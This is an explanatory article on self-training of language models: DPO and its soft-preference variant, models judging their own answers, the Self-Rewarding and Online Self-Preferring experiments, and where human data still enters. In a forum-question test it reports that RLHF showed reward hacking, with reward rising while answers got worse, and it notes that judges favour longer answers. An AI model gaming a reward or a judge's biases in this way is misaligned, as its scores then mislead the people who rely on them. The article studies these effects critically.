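# Can capable language models improve by training on their own preferences, without outside data?

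## What training on one's own preferences involves, and where outside data enters

A large language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and drawing from those probabilities. After the initial training, developers usually improve the model by training it on people's choices between pairs of answers. Collecting those choices is slow and expensive, so researchers have asked whether the model can supply them itself. It writes several answers to a question, judges which are better, and trains on those judgments. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*. They also claimed that a sufficiently capable model needs no human examples of good judging before it starts.

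### From predicting text to learning preferences

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference further training makes with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with state governors, an executive order and notes about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

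Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format, but not which of two passable answers is better. Preference data supplies that information. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected).

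Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established a common method for using such data. They fine-tuned a model on example answers, had people rank its outputs, and used those rankings to train it further by reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

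This recipe first trains a reward model on the human choices. The reward model is a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for each answer. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers an answer with reward $r_1$ to one with reward $r_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

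A penalty limits how far this can go. The quantity that training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

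### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability over the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What is left is a loss that needs nothing except preference pairs and two models' probabilities:

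$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $g$ measures how much likelier an answer has become than it was under the reference model. All probabilities are for the given prompt $x$. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

In an invented example, the prompt asks why the sky is blue. The chosen answer mentions scattered sunlight, and the rejected answer says that the sky reflects the sea. The reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so it is about seven times more likely to write the rejected answer. Training starts from the reference model, so both probability ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some updates, the log-probabilities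 are −37 and −45, a rise of 3 for the chosen answer and a fall of 7 for the rejected one. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, the difference of 10 is scaled to 1, and the loss falls to −log 0.731, or 0.313. The updates also shrink as this pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.50 to 0.27, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. If they had gone to −42 and −50, the loss would still be 0.313, but the model would be less likely to write the good answer than before training. Lambert calls this side effect preference displacement and describes it as one of DPO's core problems.

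The formula also has no term for who chose the preferred answer. If the two labels were swapped, the same calculation would train the model towards the answer about the reflected sea. The label can come from a person, a stronger model, or the model in training. Labels from another model are already common. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now consist of a frontier model's judgments of other models' outputs. Training on one's own preferences goes further by removing the outside judge, so the result depends on how good the model's own judgments are.

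### A language model as the judge

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of what they called LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model receives written instructions to evaluate answers and its reply counts as the verdict. The two main forms are pairwise comparison, where the judge reads a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie, and scoring, where the judge gives a single answer a number.

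Comparing answers in pairs can require many judgments, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. Four answers make six pairs, and 21 make 210. Scoring answers individually requires only one judgment per answer, but it can miss small differences, and absolute scores shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

Judges of either kind make systematic errors. Zheng and colleagues showed three models pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%; most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts match. Zheng and colleagues also padded 23 answers by restating a list that each answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded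 version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. These models date from 2023, and even then GPT-4 agreed with human raters on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. This figure is GPT-4's judge accuracy, the share of pairs on which a judge matches a reference label. Random guessing would score 50%.

### The loop in five steps

When the judge is the model in training, or an earlier copy of it, it is a self-judge, and the parts above close into a loop. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran it with Llama 2 70B, after some preparatory fine-tuning:

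1. Obtain prompts. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts after reading eight samples, six of them from a human-written set.
2. Sample answers. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness for them to differ.
3. Judge them. The same model scored every answer from 0 to 5. It did so three times, and the average counted.
4. Form pairs. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. When the two scores were equal, the researchers discarded the pair.
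5. Update and repeat. DPO trained the model on 3,964 such pairs. The updated model then went through the steps again and produced 6,942 pairs for the next round.

Implementations differ in how often they sample new answers from the model. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current version of the model. Yuan and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of answers before each round, so the answers became outdated as training changed the model. Zhai and colleagues sample new answers at every training step. Implementations also differ in whether the judge changes along with the model or stays fixed.

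The loop is one form of self-improvement, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes as a cycle of acquiring data, selecting it, optimising the model and refining how the model produces answers in use, with evaluation throughout. In the loop, steps 1 and 2 acquire data, steps 3 and 4 select it using only the model's own preferences, and step 5 optimises the model.

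### Where outside data enters

External data means any training input that does not come from the model itself, whether prompts, answers, labels, judging examples or another model's scores. The table lists where such data, or some other outside influence, can enter training.

| Entry point | What may come from outside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Questions or tasks that people or another model wrote | Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the prompts for Yuan and colleagues |
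| Example answers | Good answers for supervised fine-tuning before the loop | Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 human-written examples |
| Preference labels | Verdicts by people or a stronger model on which answer is better | Ouyang and colleagues used human rankings |
| Judge training | Worked examples of judging | Yuan and colleagues used 1,630 model-written judgments, keeping only those that matched human rankings |
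| Judging criteria | Written instructions on what makes an answer good | Zhai and colleagues defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality for summaries |
| Starting model's earlier training | Whatever the model learned before the loop, possibly including human preferences | Zhai and colleagues started one run from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions |
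| Checkpoint selection | An outside judge that picks which saved version of the model to keep | Claude 2 compared successive versions for Yuan and colleagues |

The last three rows add no examples to the loop's training set, but they can still matter a good deal. Yuan and colleagues tried two judging prompts on the same fine-tuned model. One awarded points step by step for qualities such as relevance, coverage and usefulness, and the other described five grades of quality as a multiple choice. Judge accuracy was 65.1% with the first and 26.6% with the second. (A score-based judge can fall below 50%, probably because tied scores count as misses.) A paragraph of human writing thus determined whether the model was usable as its own judge. A list of general principles can also guide a model's judgments, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

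Removing one outside input often means relying more on another. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) write in *On-Policy Self-Training* that in recent post-training methods "external supervision is relocated rather than removed". One method needs reference solutions, another needs correct final answers, and a third needs a stronger teacher model. Their own method, which they call data-free, has the model write its own questions and answers and uses no preference pairs. It still uses topic names such as "Abstract Algebra", prompt templates for generating the questions, and a Gemma model that Google had already trained. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of models that train their own judging. They find that many of these still use a supervised start, human-written prompts or a judging format that people designed.

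### Three readings of the claim

Zhai and colleagues fine-tune a model on outside preference examples so that it can judge answers before it starts judging its own, a step they call preference augmentation. They introduced it because small models judged little better than chance, but they say it "can be omitted for LLMs proficient in preference selection". Taken literally, this claim covers only the judge-training row of the table. In their abstract, they claim more broadly that proficient models improve "without external supervision". The two wordings leave room for three different claims.

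On the weakest reading, "without outside data" means that nobody outside the model marks answers as better or worse once self-training begins. Human-written prompts, criteria and warm-up examples are all allowed. The training run that starts from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 meets this condition.

A stricter reading allows no outside data during the loop, so the prompts must also come from the model, and no other model may score answers or choose checkpoints. The Mistral run does not meet this standard because its prompts were forum posts from an existing dataset. The wording of recent papers suggests this reading but does not always confirm it. For example, *EvoLM* (2026) reports "self-improvement without external supervision" for Qwen3-8B, with preference signals that come from contrasting the model's outputs with those of its earlier checkpoints. This description gives the source of the labels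 but not the source of the prompts.

"Without outside data" can mean that the model has never been trained on human preference data, even before the self-training loop began. If the starting model has already learned from human rankings, its judgments may reproduce those preferences, and self-training would then still rely on human data. The Mistral run doesn't meet this standard, regardless of how the developer trained the model, because Zhai and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a fifth of the dataset's prompts with the summaries that people had preferred. A proper test would have to start from a base model. Even a base model has been trained on plenty of human praise and complaint, so this reading can sensibly exclude only data that somebody collected as preferences.

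Classifications of self-training methods do not always distinguish human input during self-training from human knowledge the model learned earlier. The five-level ladder of Yang and colleagues, for instance, runs from human judgment of every example to systems that generate their own tasks and feedback. It ranks methods by the human input they need while learning continues and deliberately leaves out earlier human knowledge. A method can therefore rank high and still depend on human preferences that its starting model had already learned.

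### The benchmarks

Three public benchmarks recur in this research, and in all three a language model does the marking.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. GPT-4 usually grades the answers out of 10. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 user prompts. A judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer twice, once in each order. AlpacaEval 2 gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates how likely each answer is to beat its own. The average of these estimates is the model's win rate.

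Raw win rates favor longer answers. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told one GPT-4 model to be concise and then to be detailed, its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for length, they fit a regression on the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. The corrected win rates were 41.9% for the concise answers and 51.6% for the detailed ones. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

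Agreement at that level makes these benchmarks reasonable for ranking ordinary models. Self-trained models are harder to rank this way, because they are trained to produce answers that one language model prefers and are then judged by another, which may share the first one's weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues raised this concern about their own results. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and favored the same models as GPT-4 did.

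## Judging one's own answers: the Online Self-Preferring experiment

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they left open whether a model trained with it could label answers to new prompts by itself and learn from those labels. Several groups tried this in the first half of 2024. Zhai and colleagues called their version Online Self-Preferring (OSP). It trains the model using both which of two answers the model prefers and how strongly it prefers that answer.

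### SELF-JUDGE, the closest predecessor

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, built a method called SELF-JUDGE on Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of two kinds of example: prompts with the answer that people had preferred, and prompts with two answers, where the model had to name the better one with a single letter, A or B. They then copied the model. One copy stayed frozen and judged pairs of answers written by the other, which trained on those judgments with the DPO loss.

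On the first version of AlpacaEval, where the opponent is an older OpenAI model, the resulting model won 44.9% of comparisons. DPO on the original human pairs reached 35.1%, and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model reached 33.5%. When the judge changed along with the model instead of staying frozen, the win rate was slightly lower, at 42.4%. The judge had learned from about 44,000 human comparisons, and Lee and colleagues list this dependence on human data as a limitation.

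SELF-JUDGE keeps only the order of the two answers. Lee and colleagues also tried using the judge's probability for the winning letter as a reward in reinforcement learning. Win rates were between 26% and 30%, lower than with an ordinary reward model, and they concluded that this probability is not a calibrated score. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless use it. A probability of 95% for "A" indicates a clearer difference between the answers than 55% does, but hard labels treat the two cases alike.

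### One training step

OSP also begins with two copies of a fine-tuned model. The frozen copy is both the judge and the reference model in the loss. For each prompt, training goes through these steps:

1. The copy in training writes $K$ answers. $K$ is usually 7.
2. The frozen copy compares each answer with a blank one. The probability that the real answer is better becomes its score.
3. The answers are put in order of score, and the highest is paired with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Zhai and colleagues call this ranked pairing. If $K$ is odd, the middle answer drops out.
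4. The frozen copy compares the two answers in each pair. The judging instruction stops just before the verdict, so the next token should be "A" or "B". The model's raw scores for those two tokens, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, give the preference strength $e^{\ell_A}/(e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B})$. The judge sees each pair in both orders.
5. The copy in training takes one update on all the pairs, and the next prompt follows.

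As an invented example, suppose $K$ is 6 and the answers, numbered from best to worst, score 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.81 against the blank. The pairs are then 1 with 6, 2 with 5, and 3 with 4. In the direct comparisons, the judge prefers the higher-ranked answer with strengths of 0.92, 0.75 and 0.55.

Ranking answers by comparing each with the blank saves computation. Ranking six answers takes nine comparisons, six with the blank and three between answers, instead of the 15 needed to compare every pair. With 21 answers, it takes 31 comparisons instead of 210.

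The blank is easy to beat, though. Lee and colleagues found that rewards based on it were always close to 1 and failed to assess the answers. This does less harm in OSP, which uses the blank scores only to decide which answers to compare with each other. If the ranking orders a pair wrongly, the direct comparison can still correct it with a strength below 0.5.

### The soft-preference loss

DPO already contains an implied preference strength. In the notation used earlier for the DPO loss, it is

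$$\hat{s} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big)$$

where $y_c$ is now the higher-ranked answer and $y_r$ the lower-ranked one. The DPO loss is simply $-\log \hat{s}$, which keeps falling as $\hat{s}$ approaches 1. OSP instead tries to match $\hat{s}$ to the judge's strength $s$. It measures the mismatch by the KL divergence between the two probabilities:

$$s\log\frac{s}{\hat{s}} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-\hat{s}}$$

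Splitting the logarithms gives $s\log s + (1-s)\log(1-s)$, which depends only on the frozen judge and so has no effect on training. What remains is the soft-preference cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}} = -\big[\,s\log\hat{s} + (1-s)\log(1-\hat{s})\,\big]$$

Zhai and colleagues print this without the leading minus sign. Minimising the printed version would drive $\hat{s}$ away from $s$, towards 0 or 1. Their gradient has the right sign for the formula above, so the omission looks like a typo. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the same loss with the minus sign, under the name of an older method, conservative DPO.

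When $s$ is 1 the second term vanishes and the loss is DPO's. Otherwise the two differ in how hard they push on each pair. Differentiating the soft loss with respect to $g(y_c) - g(y_r)$ gives $-\beta(s - \hat{s})$, so a pair's weight in the update is $s - \hat{s}$. In DPO it is $1 - \hat{s}$. For the three invented pairs, the weights at the start of training, and at a later point where $\hat{s}$ has risen to 0.75 for every pair, are:

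| Pair | Judge's strength | DPO, start | Soft loss, start | DPO, later | Soft loss, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

DPO gives the near-tie between answers 3 and 4 as much weight as the clear win of answer 1 over answer 6, and keeps widening the gaps in all three pairs. The soft loss gives the near-tie almost no weight at first. Later it stops changing the gap in the second pair and narrows the gap in the third, because the model now separates those two answers more than the judge does.

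The target used in practice does not quite match the one derived in theory. Zhai and colleagues derive the target strength as $\sigma(P_c - P_r)$, where $P_c$ and $P_r$ are the probabilities that each answer beats a random answer from the model that writes them. The difference cannot exceed 1, so the target cannot exceed $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, even when one answer beats everything and the other loses to everything. The target actually used is the judge's probability for "A", which can approach 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a target of 0.73 allows $g(y_c) - g(y_r)$ to grow to 10, and a target of 0.98 allows it to grow to 39. Matching the judge's strength may still be sensible, but the derivation does not show that it maximises the objective Zhai and colleagues start from.

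The choice of $\beta$ also affects how much the target matters. The main helpfulness experiment uses $\beta = 0.001$, so the difference in log-ratios would have to be about 405 for $\hat{s}$ to reach 0.6. Unless the model moves very far from the reference, $\hat{s}$ stays near 0.5, and the loss mostly weights each pair by $s - 0.5$ without reaching a stopping point.

### Which parts of the method help

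Zhai and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to judge answers using 2% of a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. Replacing the preference strengths with hard labels, which meant using the DPO loss instead of the soft loss, worked badly. The model improved when the DPO loss fell slightly, but overfitted as it kept falling. IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for the same fixed margin on every pair, did better, and the soft loss did best.

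SELF-JUDGE had worked well with hard labels and DPO, and one possible reason for the difference is the quality of the judge. Both experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness data, but Lee and colleagues' judge matched the human label in 68% of test pairs, while this TinyLlama judge matched it in 57%. At 57%, 43 of every 100 hard labels are wrong, and they count as much as the correct ones. Using preference strengths can reduce the harm if the judge is less confident when it is wrong.

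Other researchers have also found soft labels useful, but not always with OSP's loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports training a small PaLM 2 model on preference strengths supplied by a large one. With the same loss as OSP's, the small model beat the large one's reference answers 17.2% of the time on summaries, compared with 16.9% with DPO. It did worse than DPO on helpfulness (83.3% against 86.2%) and on a planning task (76.0% against 83.2%). The proposed explanation is that for near-ties this loss trains the model to make the two answers equally likely, which doesn't improve quality. A variant that multiplies the difference in log-ratios by $2s - 1$, so that near-ties hardly count, beat DPO on all three tasks. It also came out ahead in an online test where the labels came from the trained model's own implied preferences.

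In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) use a similar weight. They train a small model on some of the human labels, use it to judge the remaining pairs, and multiply each pair's loss by a confidence that also equals $2s - 1$. With human labels for 20% of the data, this outperformed DPO on the fully human-labelled set. Their judge is a separate model, so this is not self-training, but the result suggests that preference strength is worth keeping, perhaps more as a weight on each pair than as a target to match.

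In the pairing tests, ranked pairing gave better and steadier results than random pairing. Random pairing still worked, because the soft loss can favour either answer. When the model was trained only to imitate the highest-scoring answer, its performance levelled off at a lower score. Training failed when the dataset's answers were treated as chosen and the model's own as rejected, because the fine-tuned model already wrote better answers than those in the dataset.

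Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, examined pairing more closely, using an outside reward model as the judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% when the chosen answer scored two standard deviations above the average and the rejected one two below. It reached 34.6% when the rejected answer was only one standard deviation worse than the chosen one. The middle pairs in ranked pairing are similarly close, so they may add little. When Xiao and colleagues paired the single best answer with the single worst, results fluctuated or fell as the number of answers rose from 5 to 200. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the stronger model in Zhai and colleagues' experiments, improved slightly and then declined. OSP's largest $K$, 21, is near the bottom of that range.

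The case for sampling from the current model is stronger, because two groups found that it helps. Zhai and colleagues got better results with fresh answers from the current model than with the starting model's answers or a fixed dataset. In SELF-JUDGE, Lee and colleagues measured win rates of 44.9% with fresh answers, 32.0% with answers collected beforehand from the starting model, and 28.6% with the original dataset.

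### TinyLlama needs examples of judging

The claim that capable models can skip preference augmentation rests on two models. The first is TinyLlama, which Zhai and colleagues tested on two tasks. One is helpful dialogue. The other is TL;DR, in which the model summarises a Reddit post. They measured how often TinyLlama agreed with the human choice after training on different shares of the human data, and compared it with a conventional reward model:

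| Human data used | Self-judge, helpfulness | Self-judge, summaries | Reward model, helpfulness | Reward model, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 52% | 41% | 44% |
| 2% | 57% | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| 10% | 61% | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| 50% | 66% | 71% | 62% | 65% |
| 100% | 70% | 71% | 62% | 70% |

Without training, TinyLlama judges answers no better than chance. Training on the first 2% of the data (1,525 examples for helpfulness and 1,850 for summaries) raises its accuracy by 12 points on helpfulness and 10 on summaries. The other 98% adds a further 13 and 9 points, respectively. The better answer came first in half of the judging examples and second in the rest, so the model could not succeed by favouring one position.

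Perfect agreement is not a realistic goal on summaries, because people also disagree about which one is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected the human comparisons for TL;DR in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A judge at 71% is not far below the researchers' rate.

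Surprisingly, the weaker judge made little difference. For helpfulness, the model trained with 2% of the data scored 0.955, against 0.958 with all of it. For summaries, the scores were 3.01 and 2.97, a difference well within the variation between runs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate reward model, fell from 0.932 to 0.924 on helpfulness and from 2.78 to 1.82 on summaries.

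Zhai and colleagues attribute the last drop to the reward model, whose accuracy on summaries they give as 53% in the text but 57% in their table. The table and the appendix both give 53% for helpfulness, so the figure in the text probably comes from the wrong column. The corrected figure makes their explanation less convincing, because OSP worked on helpfulness with a self-judge that was also 57% accurate. The tasks differ, but accuracy alone does not explain why one method succeeded and the other failed.

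The helpfulness scores come from SteamSHP, a preference model. Lee and colleagues describe it as comparing an answer with a blank one, which gave them rewards close to 1. Every method that Zhai and colleagues tried with the full data scored between 0.896 and 0.958, so the scale has little room to separate a good model from a very good one.

GPT-4 also favoured OSP in direct comparisons, for instance in 74 of 100 against IPO on summaries. But in the published examples for helpfulness, a user asks about uuz, a Mongolian dish, and the answers printed for the RLHF, DPO and IPO models are all about growing patchouli. GPT-4's comments nevertheless describe these answers as confirming what the dish is. Either the paper printed the wrong answers, or GPT-4 misread what it was comparing. GPT-4 praises the detail of the winning answer, which agrees with the user that uuz is slow-cooked mutton, but the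 dish is presumably buuz, which are steamed dumplings.

A further test used questions from two online forums, on baking and academic life, with judges trained only on the helpfulness data. OSP with 2% of that data did better than OSP with all of it. RLHF with the full data showed serious reward hacking, as its reward went up while the answers got worse.

### Mistral starts without them

The second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, agreed with the human choice on 67% of TL;DR pairs without any training as a judge. TinyLlama had to train on a tenth of the dataset, roughly 9,000 examples, to reach the same accuracy. Zhai and colleagues therefore skipped preference augmentation and ran OSP directly. Mistral wrote 21 summaries for each of 200 prompts, or 4,200 in total, which yielded 2,000 pairs. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 95% of comparisons.

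They also ran an online version of Self-Rewarding Language Models with the same judging instruction, still using DPO. OSP improved more from the same number of prompts, and its lead grew with $K$. Part of that lead may come from extra training pairs, since at $K = 21$ OSP gets ten pairs from each prompt and the Self-Rewarding version gets one. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the extra pairs from that of the soft loss.

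The 95% figure depends on the starting version of Mistral more than it first appears. OSP's opponent was Mistral after its warm-up on human-preferred summaries for a fifth of the TL;DR prompts, although Zhai and colleagues call it "the original model" in their introduction. Based on the proportions given for TinyLlama, the warm-up used about 18,500 summaries, ten times as many examples as TinyLlama received in the 2% setting. It did not include the rejected summaries or any examples of judging.

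Training on preferred answers can improve a model's judging as well as its writing. When Lee and colleagues added human-preferred answers to their judge's training, keeping the number of judging examples the same, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 68.3%. The effect is small, and nobody measured it for Mistral. But the fine-tuned version of Mistral was presumably the judge during training, since OSP uses the starting checkpoint as its judge.

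The model had probably been trained on preference data even earlier. *La Plateforme* (2023), Mistral AI's announcement of the service that first offered Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, says that the company fine-tunes its instructed models on annotations and uses alignment techniques that include DPO. It does not specify whose preferences the company used or which methods it applied to which model. The run does show, however, that this model could improve on summaries without being taught to judge them.

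The fine-tuning may also have made Mistral worse. Reddit users write short, careless summaries of their own posts, and a model that imitates them may lose some of its ability to write clearly. One of the two published summaries from the fine-tuned model, before OSP, begins "lost my skin gets tighter, more weight, not tummy tuck". After OSP, the model summarised the same post in two coherent sentences. Self-training may have taught the model something new or restored what the original instruct model could already do. A comparison with the unmodified model would help settle this, but Zhai and colleagues do not report one.

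Answer length may also have inflated the 95%, which is not corrected for it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their self-judges tend to favour longer answers and that OSP models write longer ones as a result. GPT-4 may also favour longer answers. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length in human evaluations of summaries, the preference for their trained models fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. An effect of that size would leave most of Mistral's gain intact, but a language model judge that favours longer answers could produce a larger effect.

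### Is capability the reason?

An experiment would have to run weak and strong models both with and without preference augmentation to show that capability decides whether a model needs it. Zhai and colleagues report only a weak model, TinyLlama, with augmentation and a strong model, Mistral, without it. They infer from TinyLlama's near-chance accuracy that training it on its own judgments without augmentation would fail. That inference is reasonable, but judge accuracy is not a precise guide to the outcome, since a drop from 71% to 62% made little difference to OSP. They also don't report Mistral with augmentation, so it is unclear how much augmentation would have helped it.

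Besides capability, the two models also differ in developer and training data. TinyLlama is a base model, while Mistral had already learned to follow instructions. A base model may recognise the better summary and still fail to put a sensible probability on the letter A or B, because it has never learned to treat the judging prompt as a task. Zhai and colleagues mention the lack of instruction tuning when they explain why small models judge poorly. If so, part of what TinyLlama learned from its 1,850 examples was how to answer the judging prompt.

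Comparisons within one family of models remove some of these differences. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the smallest of three PaLM 2 models agreed with people about summaries 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. Part of the smallest model's lower score may come from a stronger bias towards the summary in one position. Lee and colleagues saw a similar trend in judges trained on human comparisons, from 67.8% with Llama 2 7B to 72.1% with the 13B version. So larger models tend to judge better, which supports the first half of the capability claim. Neither result shows that a model above some level of accuracy will improve when it trains on its own verdicts.

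For that second half, the only evidence from OSP is one model on one task, and summarising is a favourable case because the judge has the post and can check a summary against it without outside knowledge. The judging instruction also spells out four criteria, the same ones on which Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries. For helpfulness, the instruction is only to choose the most helpful and honest response, and TinyLlama's accuracy was lower than on summarising at every amount of training data. Zhai and colleagues did not run Mistral on the helpfulness task.

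## Retraining the judge together with the model

OSP keeps its judge frozen, so the judge doesn't improve during training. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, each new model judges the answers that train the next one. If learning to write better answers also makes the model a better judge, each round's labels will be more accurate than the last round's, and the gains can compound. If the judge gets worse, its mistakes can compound too.

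Another, more modest reason to retrain the judge is that answers change during training, and a judge that could rank the early ones may struggle with the later ones. *J-Zero* (2026) adapts a judge alongside the model that answers for this purpose, and treats higher scores on fixed tests of judging as a side effect. Retraining does not guarantee either benefit. In the SELF-JUDGE experiment, Lee and colleagues got slightly better results with a frozen judge than with a changing one.

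### Three generations of Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues call their three models M1, M2 and M3. M1 is Llama 2 70B after supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and examples of judging. M1 judged its own answers to produce the training pairs for M2, and M2 did the same for M3. The three models therefore cover only two rounds of self-training.

Following the judging prompt, the model awards an answer up to five points, one at a time. The first is for relevance, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, the third for answering the basics usefully, the fourth for a clear and well-organised reply in the manner of an AI assistant, and the fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification before giving the score. Averaging three such scores gives finer distinctions than whole points, so fewer answers tie.

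The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. In direct comparisons of M1 and M2, GPT-4 preferred M2 in 55.5% of cases and M1 in 11.7%, and rated the rest as ties. M3 beat M2 by a similar margin. In the researchers' own blind comparison, the models' advantage over an ordinary fine-tuned model also grew with each generation.

Training on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones was important. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model only to imitate 11,254 of its answers with perfect scores, it won 29% of comparisons with the ordinary fine-tuned model and lost 30%.

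Average answer length rose from 1,092 (presumably characters) for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. The reported win rates are not corrected for length, and a later replication suggests that this can matter a lot. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Zhou, Guo and colleagues ran three rounds with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0% by the third.

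Gains in mathematics were weak. On MT-Bench, the average score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10 between M1 and M3, and AlpacaEval showed no improvement on mathematics and logic questions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues note that their prompts resembled everyday requests to an assistant and included few reasoning tasks. They also suggest that the training mainly helps the model make better use of what it already knows.

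### Where the judging skill came from

After fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers alone, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Adding 1,630 judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added another 3.0 points, raising it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The test set seems to cover only about 190 prompts, so part of the gain from self-training could be chance.

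If the 3-point gain is real, it is still interesting, because neither round added judging examples. Yuan and colleagues think the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general, and judging is an instruction-following task.

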